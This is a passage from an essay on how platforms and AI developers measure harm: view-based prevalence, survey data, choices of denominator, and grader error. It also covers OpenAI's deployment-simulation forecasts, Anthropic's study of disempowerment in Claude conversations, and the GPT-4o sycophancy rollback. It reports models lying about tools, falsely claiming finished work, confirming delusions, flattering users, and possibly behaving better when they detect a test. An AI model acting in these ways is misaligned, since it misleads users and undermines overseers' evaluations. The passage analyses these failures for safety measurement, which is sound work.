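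YouTube's sampling design represents views of its videos well, including videos too new to have a score. But people also encounter harmful material in places that are harder to sample. According to Reuters' *Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram report seeing* (2026), Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a deposition that most sexually explicit images on the app are sent by private message, and that Meta has to consider users' privacy when it reviews those messages. A rate based on posts in people's feeds would miss most of these images, however large the sample.

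A representative sample also produces an average, which can hide what happens to one group. Suppose teenagers account for 5% of views and 0.5% of what they see is violating, compared with 0.05% for everyone else. The overall rate is 0.07%. If the teenagers' rate then doubles while everyone else's halves, the overall rate is still 0.07%. Exposure may well differ by age in practice. In August 2026, lawyers for 29 US states suing Meta showed a jury internal company documents. The states say these show that teenagers on Instagram were more likely than adults to see harmful content (MLex, 2026). Companies could make changes within a group visible by publishing rates by age group.

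How well a violation rate tracks harm depends on the company's rules at the time. YouTube warns that its rate may rise temporarily after it bans something new, even if people are watching the same videos. The rate may fall when a company permits something it used to ban. Meta changed its rules in January 2025. Its policy director, Benjamin Good, told an Australian royal commission in July 2026 that the changes aimed to let people say things on its platforms that they were already saying in Congress and on the news, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Posts that the new rules allowed no longer counted as violations, so Meta's rates before and after that month don't measure the same thing, even if no one changed a rule to improve a figure.

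Rules also leave out much that people find harmful. In slides about a user survey, later a court exhibit, Meta (2024) noted that one of its existing measures focused on "policy-violating experiences" and that users also had bad experiences for other reasons.

The clearest evidence against the assumption of stable labels comes from Meta. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, its estimate of the prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that prevalence only "appeared to increase", because it had improved its reviewers' training and workflow during the quarter, which changed how they labeled the samples. If Meta is right, the newer figure is probably more accurate and the earlier figures were too low. Nobody outside the company can check this explanation, and a company has more reason to look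 for one when a rate goes up than when it goes down.

Labeling errors have such a large effect because violations are so rare. Suppose 0.10% of views are violating, and reviewers catch 90% of those but also wrongly flag 0.05% of the acceptable ones. The measured rate is then about 0.09% + 0.05% = 0.14%. More than a third of that comes from wrong flags, even though reviewers who wrongly flag one acceptable view in 2,000 are very accurate by ordinary standards. If better training cuts the wrong flags to 0.01% of acceptable views, the measured rate falls to 0.10%, although users see the same content as before.

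In the same report, from March 2026, Meta said that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, for the first half of 2026, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credited the use of large language models "to close enforcement gaps", which may fully explain the fall. But if Meta kept to its plan, it also changed how it measured prevalence in that report, and an outsider can't tell how much of the fall came from enforcement and how much from the new measurement method.

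AI graders could improve these estimates. They would allow larger samples, which would reduce the sampling error for rare violations, and a single model with fixed instructions should be more consistent than a changing group of reviewers. But the grader and the enforcement system could miss the same violations. If a company used similar models for both, a type of violating post that the enforcement model failed to recognize would stay on the site and the grader would label it acceptable, so the measured rate would be too low where enforcement was weakest. Human reviewers would need to keep checking a random part of the sample, including views that the grader had labeled acceptable.

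A change in training or grader doesn't have to break the series. A company could keep a sample from the previous quarter, label it again under the new procedure, and publish both results. The difference between them would be the effect of the new procedure.

### The dispute over Facebook in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, published the report *Safety Off*. Its researchers collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half Republicans and half Democrats. The comments came from the six months before and the six months after January 2025, when Meta cut back its automated enforcement. In an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, the center said that violent threats and hate had quadrupled. Meta replied that, by its own data, the prevalence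 of hate speech had stayed stable throughout 2025.

Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) also gives the total number of comments in each period, which allows shares to be calculated. The total grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had begun recommending political content more actively.

| Comments | Before | After | Change in number | Share before | Share after | Change in share |
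|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | × 4.2 | 0.08% | 0.14% | × 1.7 |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | × 4.3 | 0.31% | 0.54% | × 1.7 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | × 2.5 | 0.71% | 0.71% | none |
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | × 2.5 | | | |

The total number of comments grew by a factor of 2.5, which therefore accounts for more of the growth in hateful comments than the remaining factor of 1.7. That 1.7 is still a large increase in the chance that any one comment is hateful. Bullying grew almost exactly as much as comments overall, so these figures provide no evidence that a typical comment became more likely to be bullying.

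The Center used two of OpenAI's language models to label the comments, and Ynet reports an accuracy of about 79% after manual checks. This probably means that 79% of the flagged comments were abusive, because mislabeling 21% of all the comments would have produced about 1.6 million errors, and the models flagged only about 100,000 comments. False flags could make the trend look smaller than it was. If the models wrongly flagged the same small share of all comments in both periods, removing those errors would show that the share of hate grew about 2 times, rather than 1.7.

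The timing of the collection could matter more, because moderators and users go on deleting comments for months. If the researchers gathered both sets at about the same time, there had been more time to delete the older comments, which would make the earlier period look cleaner than it was. Late deletions do happen, as Ynet reports that many of the comments the Center had highlighted disappeared shortly before the report came out.

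Meta and the Center measure different things. Meta estimates what share of all views on Facebook are of hateful content. The Center counted comments, however few people saw them, and only comments aimed at 100 politicians. If comments aimed at these politicians made up one in a thousand views on Facebook, and the hateful share of them rose from 0.31% to 0.54%, Facebook's overall rate would rise by about 0.0002 percentage points. Meta publishes its rates to the nearest 0.01 percentage points, so its figure could stay the same even if abuse of these politicians quadrupled.

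The two sides also used different baselines. The Center compared the months before the change with the months after it, while a stable rate throughout 2025 covers months that nearly all fall after it. Meta's own rates from before and after January 2025 are hard to compare because the rules changed. The Center avoided that problem by judging all the comments by Meta's current rules, according to *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026), a *WIRED* article. The rise the Center found therefore doesn't come from holding the later comments to a stricter standard than Meta's.

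Other evidence fits the Center's claim that Meta now removes much less. At the royal commission, lawyers showed Good that Facebook had acted on 5.8 million items of hate speech in the last quarter of 2024 but only 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of 79%. The Jerusalem Post reported that when asked for a plausible explanation, Good answered, "I truly don't know." At least three explanations could reconcile this fall with a stable prevalence. Much of what Meta used to remove may now be allowed, or may have been acceptable all along and removed by mistake, or may have had so few views that leaving it up hardly affects the rate, though it could still hurt the people it attacked.

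Engadget reported that Meta's own figures for early 2025 showed an increase in bullying and harassment on Facebook, whereas the Center's data show no increase as a share of comments.

The Center's evidence is good enough to show that these 100 politicians received far more abuse, and that threats and hate grew faster than comments did. It is weaker evidence of the cause, because the first six months included a presidential election, the second six months included the start of a new administration, and there was no comparison group of politicians on a site whose rules hadn't changed. It is also weak evidence of what an average Facebook user sees, which is the only thing Meta's reply addresses. Meta could settle much of this by publishing the prevalence of hate in comments on politicians' posts for both periods, labeled by the same reviewers under the same rules.

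### Asking people what they experienced

Arturo Béjar told a US Senate subcommittee that he led Facebook's work on protecting users from 2009 to 2015 (Bejar, 2023, *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*). He later returned to the company to work on Instagram. He argues that a company should measure harm by asking users about it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he told senators that the way to track unwanted sexual advances is to ask teenagers whether they received one in the last seven days, because "they are going to know".

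In 2021, Meta surveyed Instagram users about harmful experiences using its Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, the survey covered almost 240,000 users and 22 kinds of harm. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days, a figure Fortune (2023) reported from a hearing. In the same age group, 19% said they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images, and about 8% said they had seen somebody harm themselves or threaten to.

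Survey figures also depend on their denominators. Béjar had also told Meta's executives in an email that 24.4% of young teenagers reported unwanted advances. According to NDTV, that was a share of those who had reported a bad experience of any kind in the past week, while the 13% was a share of everyone surveyed in the age group. The two figures agree if about 53% of these teenagers had a bad experience (13 ÷ 24.4). According to the email, 51% of all Instagram users did.

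At first sight, 19% of young teenagers seeing unwanted nudity seems impossible to reconcile with a nudity rate below 0.1% of views. But the survey counts people over a period and the view rate counts single views. If a share p of views is violating and someone sees v posts in a week, the chance of seeing at least one violation is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^v

If p is 0.065%, the middle of Instagram's range for nudity in the third quarter of 2025, someone who sees 325 posts in a week (fewer than 50 a day) has a 19% chance of seeing at least one that breaks the nudity rule. At 1,000 posts a week, the chance is 48%. The rate comes from four years after the survey, and the calculation assumes that the nudity question covered seven days and that violations are spread evenly among users. In practice, violations probably cluster, so that some people see many and most see none, which lowers the share of people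 affected. Still, the calculation shows that even when the rate per view looks negligible, a large minority of users can see a violation in a given week.

The formula can't account for the 13% who received sexual advances, because most of that difference comes from the two methods counting different things. An advance usually arrives as a message, which may be polite. A reviewer who saw a stranger's compliment to a 14-year-old would often find no broken rule, even though the girl knew what the man wanted. Béjar made this point to the senators when he said that "it doesn't matter what the message is." A survey can pick up such harm, nearly all of which would be missed by a sample of posts labeled against written rules.

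Surveys also have weaknesses. Mosseri called self-reports "notoriously problematic" in his deposition, according to Reuters. People differ in what they consider unwanted, and they misremember dates, so they may include something that happened three weeks ago. People who had a bad experience may also be more willing to answer, and a sample of 240,000 doesn't remove that bias. But only a very large bias would make the result reassuring. If teenagers who had received an advance were twice as likely to respond as others, the true figure would be about 7% instead of 13%, or one in 14 every week.

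A company also can't use a survey to decide which posts to remove or to check whether its classifier has improved, and the view rate is better suited to those tasks. Béjar proposed that Meta disclose survey results on every earnings call so that investors and the public would see them regularly (ABC 17 News, *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress*). Mosseri said Meta does not generally share its survey results. In July 2026, Béjar told a Tennessee jury that the company had restricted the findings of its 2021 survey even among its own staff (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*). The public therefore gets a new view rate every half year, but the best-known figures on what teenagers experience on Instagram are five years old and came out through a whistleblower and the courts.

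## Failure rates for chatbots and the choice of denominator

A YouTube video is the same for everyone who watches it, so a reviewer only has to label it once to judge all its views. A chatbot writes each answer for one person, and usually nobody else reads it. A video platform can lower its violative view rate by removing a video before it spreads. But a chatbot's user has already read the answer by the time anyone could remove it, so the developer can lower the failure rate only by changing the model or the filters around it.

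Failures are also harder to notice. Users of a social network can report a stranger's post, but only the person who asked for a chatbot's answer sees it, and that person may like the answer. The same words can also be harmless or dangerous depending on the earlier conversation, so a grader has to read that as well as the answer. A question about the largest safe dose of a painkiller is ordinary from someone with a headache but alarming from someone who wrote an hour earlier that they wanted to die. OpenAI also says that some requests look ordinary until one reads the earlier signs of distress.

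Sampling is simpler for a chatbot than for a video site. Each answer has about one reader, so a random sample of answers is also a random sample of exposures. It is less obvious what should count as one exposure.

### Messages, conversations, users and decisions

Suppose a million people use a chatbot in one week. Each has ten conversations of five turns, where a turn is one user message and the chatbot's answer. The chatbot fails 5,000 times, each time with a different user. Its failure rate is then 1 in 10,000 turns, 1 in 2,000 conversations or 1 in 200 user-weeks, and a company could truthfully publish any of the three.

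These rates don't always move together. If conversations become twice as long and the failure rate per turn stays the same, the share of conversations with a failure nearly doubles. If the chatbot gains millions of trivial exchanges, such as requests to set a timer, the rate per turn falls even though nobody's risk has changed.

The best unit depends on how the harm arises. A single answer can cause harm if it gives instructions for making a weapon, so a rate per turn suits that kind of failure. A rate per conversation is better for harm that builds up over many replies. For example, a chatbot can agree with a user's suspicions about a neighbor 40 times without any one reply breaking a rule, and only someone who grades the whole conversation would see the problem. A parent who wants to know how likely their child is to encounter a failure would get the closest estimate from a rate per user-week.

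A fourth possible unit is the decision that the AI system influenced. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, uses a hospital example to show how much the choice of denominator matters. The finest denominator is the model inference, which is any output of the system, including risk scores that no clinician looks at. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of inferences. The next is the AI-assisted decision, in which the system recommends something and a clinician responds. The coarsest is the patient encounter in which an AI system was active in any way.

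If a hospital recorded 10 harms in a month with 1 million inferences, 20,000 AI-assisted decisions and 5,000 such encounters, its rates would be:

| Denominator | Number in the month | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model inference | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI-assisted decision | 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Patient encounter | 5,000 | 1 in 500 |

The numbers are invented, but a 200-fold difference is realistic if a stay triggers hundreds of outputs. Santoro argues that each denominator also implies a different view of who is responsible. For instance, measuring harm per inference attributes it to a software error, while measuring it per decision also takes into account the clinician who accepted or rejected the advice.

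The decision seems the most useful denominator of the three, because it leaves out background outputs that affected nobody. Most electronic health records don't mark which decisions an AI system informed, though Santoro thinks better logging could fix this. Even then, showing that the AI caused the harms would require a comparison group, since some patients would have come to harm under unassisted care too. Santoro also wants hospitals to break the rate down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an overall rate can hide what happens to particular groups, just as a platform's average can hide what happens to teenagers.

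Decisions are even harder to count for a consumer chatbot, because people usually make them away from the screen. AI companies have instead published rates per message, per conversation and per weekly user.

### From a rate per turn to a rate per person

The formula that converts a view rate into the chance that a person sees a violation also works for chatbots. Suppose the chatbot fails in 10 of every 100,000 turns, and a user has 50 turns a week, or 2,600 a year. If failures are independent and equally likely in every turn, the chance of meeting at least one is:

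In a week: 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50 ≈ 0.5%

In a year: 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^2,600 ≈ 23%

A failure rate of 0.01% per turn therefore means that nearly a quarter of such users meet a failure within a year.

But failures probably aren't independent. People tend to come back to the same subjects, and someone who asks a chatbot about their illness every night has many more chances to receive bad medical advice than someone who uses it to write code. Suppose all the failures happen to 2% of users, and the total stays the same. For a million users, the two cases compare as follows:

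| | Spread evenly | Confined to 2% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in a year | 260,000 | 260,000 |
| Users who meet one in a given week | 0.50% | 0.44% |
| Users who meet one in a year | 23% | 2% |
| Failures per affected user in a year | 1.1 | 13 |

The weekly figures are almost the same, so outsiders can't tell the two cases apart if a company publishes only those. To show the difference, the company would have to follow the same accounts for months and publish how many people had one failure, how many had two, and so on.

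How failures are distributed across users matters more for some kinds of failure than for others. Thirteen invented book titles are a nuisance whether they reach one person or thirteen. But encouraging one person's delusion thirteen times is probably much worse than encouraging thirteen people's delusions once each, because every repetition can strengthen the belief.

### OpenAI's figures on suicidal planning

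OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder calculated that this is about 1.2 million people a week, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also reported that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

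Dividing one figure by the other does not show how many such messages each person at risk sends, because the two figures differ in definition as well as in unit. The 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the 0.05% also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. If someone writes that everyone would be better off without them, the message might count toward the 0.05% without the person counting toward the 0.15%.

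In two other pairs of figures from the same announcement, the user and message figures do appear to share a definition. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of weekly users and in 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%. Both pairs suggest that these signs are strongly clustered among certain users. If the average user sent 50 messages a week and signs of psychosis or mania were spread evenly across messages, they would appear among about 0.5% of users, seven times the share that OpenAI found. This factor is rough, because the 50 messages are an assumption and a published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. But there would be some clustering if the average user sent more than about seven messages a week, or 15 after allowing for rounding.

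The weekly figure for suicidal planning doesn't determine the yearly one either. The share over a year would still be 0.15% of users if the same people showed these signs every week, but about 7.5% if each week's group were independent of the last.

All of these figures describe what users write, so they measure how often a dangerous situation arises, not how often ChatGPT handles it badly. OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its standards for suicide and self-harm had become 65% less common, but it didn't give the rate before or after. It did publish rates for a test of more than 1,000 conversations chosen to be difficult, in which the new model complied with OpenAI's standards 91% of the time and the previous one 77%. OpenAI warned that error rates on such tests don't represent average use.

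### Forecasting failure rates before release

OpenAI has since published much more detailed failure rates, as part of a method for predicting them before a model's release. Developers usually test a new model on prompts that somebody wrote or selected to be hard. Like TechCrunch's ten attempts, such tests don't show how often users make similar requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, instead replayed real ChatGPT conversations with the new model. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

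1. Draw user messages at random from recent traffic, keep each conversation up to that message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
4. Have a grader label each answer for every category on the list. The share it labels as failures is the forecast.
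5. After release, run the same grader on the model's real answers and compare.

The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering. It had separate instructions for each of 20 categories. Eleven cover harmful content and sensitive conversations, such as hate, help with crimes, self-harm and reinforcing delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

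The researchers made the forecasts for three of these releases in hindsight. The fairest test is GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. They registered forecasts for it on March 6, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main analysis uses the April forecasts. The researchers later found two errors in the figures they were comparing the simulation with, and correcting each one made the simulation look worse.

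### How good the forecasts were

Before releasing a model, a developer first wants to know which failures will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They pooled three releases and included only the nine categories of banned content that the existing test measures. The real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the existing test did so in 7.

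Three of the older test's six misses concern extremism. No model failed any of its extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 cases and the older test in 7 of 10, a small gap for so few cases. The extremism result still shows a weakness of the older test, which detected no change in a category whose real rate changed severalfold.

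OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of actual rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. A developer could also assume that the new model will fail as often as the last one, which requires no simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories and not significantly better overall (p = 0.66).

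The researchers point out that the simulation was closer than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors the simulation, because a category qualifies only if the previous rate was wrong by at least that much, and nobody knows before the release which categories will qualify. Still, large changes are what a developer most needs to know about, and a forecast of no change cannot provide any warning of them.

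These are some of the rates per 100,000 turns:

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. At the observed rate, someone with 50 turns a week would have a 10% chance of encountering at least one such lie each week, if the lies were independent.

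The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, while using the old rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 3. An error this large could lead a developer to release a model with a problem that the simulation had apparently ruled out, and Williams and colleagues accept that it limits how much anyone can yet rely on the method.

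To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Both the model and the conversations matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment, including the tools. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because it is easier for engineers to make an environment more realistic than to predict what users will ask next.

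The environment is hardest to simulate for agents, which edit files and send requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this model a copy of the code and a record of earlier tool responses, among other aids. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulation was run without those aids.

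Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that models rarely classify them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the samples in each group of traditional tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use, which would make the measured failure rate too low.

### What the simulation leaves out

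The rates describe only part of what people do with OpenAI's models. The researchers left out:

- Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT users can choose for conversations they don't want to keep
- conversations with file attachments
- ChatGPT Enterprise, and use by OpenAI's employees
- the API, through which other companies build products on the models
- the coding agent Codex, apart from the separate experiment with staff sessions
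- users who don't allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data
- models other than the GPT-5 series' Thinking versions

Some of these gaps could matter a great deal. People may prefer a Temporary Chat for the subjects where a failure would do the most harm, such as suicide or abuse. Companion apps built on the API may also have quite different users and instructions. The published rate for self-harm failures, 3.7 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, might be higher or lower in the excluded traffic, and there is no way to tell which from OpenAI's data.

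The simulation also stops after one answer, and the replayed conversations come from people who were talking to the old model. If a new model is more willing to write sexual content, users will notice and ask for more of it, but the simulation doesn't capture those requests. It also can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When two models were compared, replaying WildChat correctly predicted which would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time.

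*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this test to five models. In six categories closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. Most WildChat conversations are short, and 3% contain only a greeting, so they rarely give a model the chance to fail at a long task. An outside auditor could use WildChat to estimate roughly how often a chatbot produces hateful content, but not how often an agent lies about what it has done. Only OpenAI's models have been checked against real traffic in this way, so an auditor who tests another company's model doesn't know how large the error is.

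### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

OpenAI's graders labeled single answers, which makes it hard to detect harm that builds up over a long exchange. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) graded whole conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for disempowerment. They define this as a person coming to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than whether it happened.

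The sample was 1,499,397 randomly selected conversations from consumer accounts on Claude.ai in one week of December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of distortion. If a rating was moderate or severe, the larger model also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

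The table combines rates from the paper with those in a summary by Anthropic.

| Kind of distortion | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | The user hands over moral judgment | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

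Mild cases of each kind were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were prophets or that government agencies were stalking them.

The rates vary so much by topic that the overall average is a poor guide to the risk of any particular use. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which make up about 40% of all use. If new programming conversations doubled the total, the overall rate would fall by nearly half, but a person asking Claude about a failing marriage would be at the same risk as before. A rate calculated only from conversations about relationships would stay the same.

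The researchers didn't link conversations by the same user, so their data don't show how many people the severe cases involved. Anthropic says the patterns mostly involve users who repeatedly seek guidance on emotional decisions, which suggests that some users account for several cases. It also acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss what develops over time. Any metric that uses the message as its unit may miss the same developments.

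Incident counts based on user complaints would have missed these cases, because users almost never report this kind of harm while it is happening. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average only when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgment. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations well.

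In the same sample, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the riskiest topics. The increase may reflect a change in Claude, in how people use it, or in who clicks the rating buttons. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

They think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, since many people who act on bad advice never come back to report it. That assumes the grader's false positives don't outweigh the unreported cases, but when failures are this rare, even a few false positives can matter.

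### When the grader is wrong

Wrong flags inflate a chatbot's measured failure rate just as they do a platform's, and by a larger factor when failures are rarer. Suppose a chatbot fails in 100 of a million conversations, and a grader catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable conversations. It flags 90 real failures and about 1,000 acceptable conversations. The measured rate is therefore 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.01%, even though the grader classifies about 99.9% of conversations correctly.

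OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote to its mental health figures, and says it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

If r is the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the grader catches and f the share of acceptable conversations that it wrongly flags, the measured rate m is:

m = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives a standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen:

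r = (m − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.109% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001) recovers the true rate of 0.01%. But this works only if f is known very precisely. If the company believes f is 0.1% and it is really 0.11%, the corrected rate is twice the true one. If f is really 0.09%, the corrected rate is negative. To estimate f to within a tenth of its value, people would have to label about 380,000 acceptable conversations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that such corrections also become unstable when the grader is weak, because s − f is then small and dividing by it magnifies every error.

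An easier remedy is to have people read the conversations the grader flagged. In the example there are about 1,090 of these, and reading them all would show that only 90 are failures. The ten failures the grader missed are much harder to find, because they are among the almost 999,000 conversations it passed. Privacy concerns can rule out even the easier check. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, had automated graders process the Claude conversations so that no researcher would read them.

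*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest handles this in its daily measurements. Pinterest's staff apply the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. They also distrust a sudden rise until experts have checked the flagged items that contributed most to it. In their experience, false positives usually fall just short of breaking a rule, so an inflated rate can still point to content users would dislike.

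Graders can also understate the rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect grader's estimate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. For the grader in the example, missed failures and false alarms cancel out at a true rate of about 1%. Above that rate, missed failures outnumber false alarms, so the estimate is too low.

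A grader that misses most failures can make a bad system look safe. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a grader for AI agents that carry out transactions caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If such a grader caught a fifth of individual failures and never flagged a good answer, it would report a failure rate of 10% when the true rate was 50%. The grader in the study reported no failures on one set of conversations. The paper concludes that a rate of zero from a grader like this puts no limit on the true rate unless people check some of the conversations.

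Such errors are hard to rule out in the Claude figures. Sharma and colleagues compared the grader with one person's labels on 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. The two ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. But a moderate case that the grader called severe would still count as within one level. Moderate reality distortion, at roughly 1 in 245 conversations, was about five times as common as severe. If the grader had rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, they would make up more than half of the cases it labelled severe. A check on 50 conversations is too small to exclude that error rate.

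The researchers found one clear error of this kind. They had also asked the grader to flag users who treated Claude as an authority over them, for example by calling it "Master", but the second most common pattern among the flagged conversations was the reverse, with users making Claude call them master. Sharma and colleagues say that their results give a broad picture rather than precise rates, which seems right. The large differences between topics are much more believable than the difference between 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 2,100.

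Grader error also limits what OpenAI's forecasts can show. The same grader labeled the simulated and real answers, so its consistent mistakes affect both and cancel out of the comparison. An accurate forecast shows that the simulation predicted what the grader would flag after release, but the flagged answers could still include many that a person would accept. A low measured rate does limit false positives, since a grader that flags 3.7 in 100,000 answers for self-harm can't wrongly flag more than that. It could still miss most of the real failures, and people would have to read unflagged answers to find out.

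Reviewers might disagree about whether a chatbot's response is acceptable. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's responses on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

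## Time-to-mitigation and reach before removal

A failure rate measures how often an AI system fails while a fault lasts, but not how long the fault lasts or how many people it reaches. Time-to-mitigation and reach before removal measure these, but they can rank failures differently. A fault that lasts only hours in a busy service can reach millions of people, while one that lasts months in a little-used feature may reach almost nobody.

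### Where the clock starts and stops

Time-to-mitigation for the same events can vary widely depending on when a company starts and stops the clock. The company can start it when the failure enters the product, when it first harms someone, when a user first reports it, when the company detects it, or when staff confirm it. The company can stop the clock when it blocks the worst outputs, restores an earlier version (a rollback), or confirms through checks on real use that the failure has gone (a verified fix).

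In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users had the old version back overnight, and paying users were due to get it later on April 29.

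| Clock starts | Days to the prompt change, April 27 | Days to the end of the rollback, April 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout begins, April 24 | 3 | 5 |
| Rollout ends, April 25 | 2 | 4 |
| Problem is clear to OpenAI, April 27 | 0 | 2 |

OpenAI could truthfully report that it responded within a day or that the failure lasted five days. Even five days may be too short, because a count from the first warning would start before the public release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, and the small number of users who tried the update before the rollout presumably met the same behavior. OpenAI released it despite the testers' concerns because the trial users liked it.

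The end point is also debatable. The prompt change was only a partial remedy, and OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy before or after the rollback. Its pre-release checks at the time did not include a test for sycophancy. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the restored version was probably still sycophantic, though less so.

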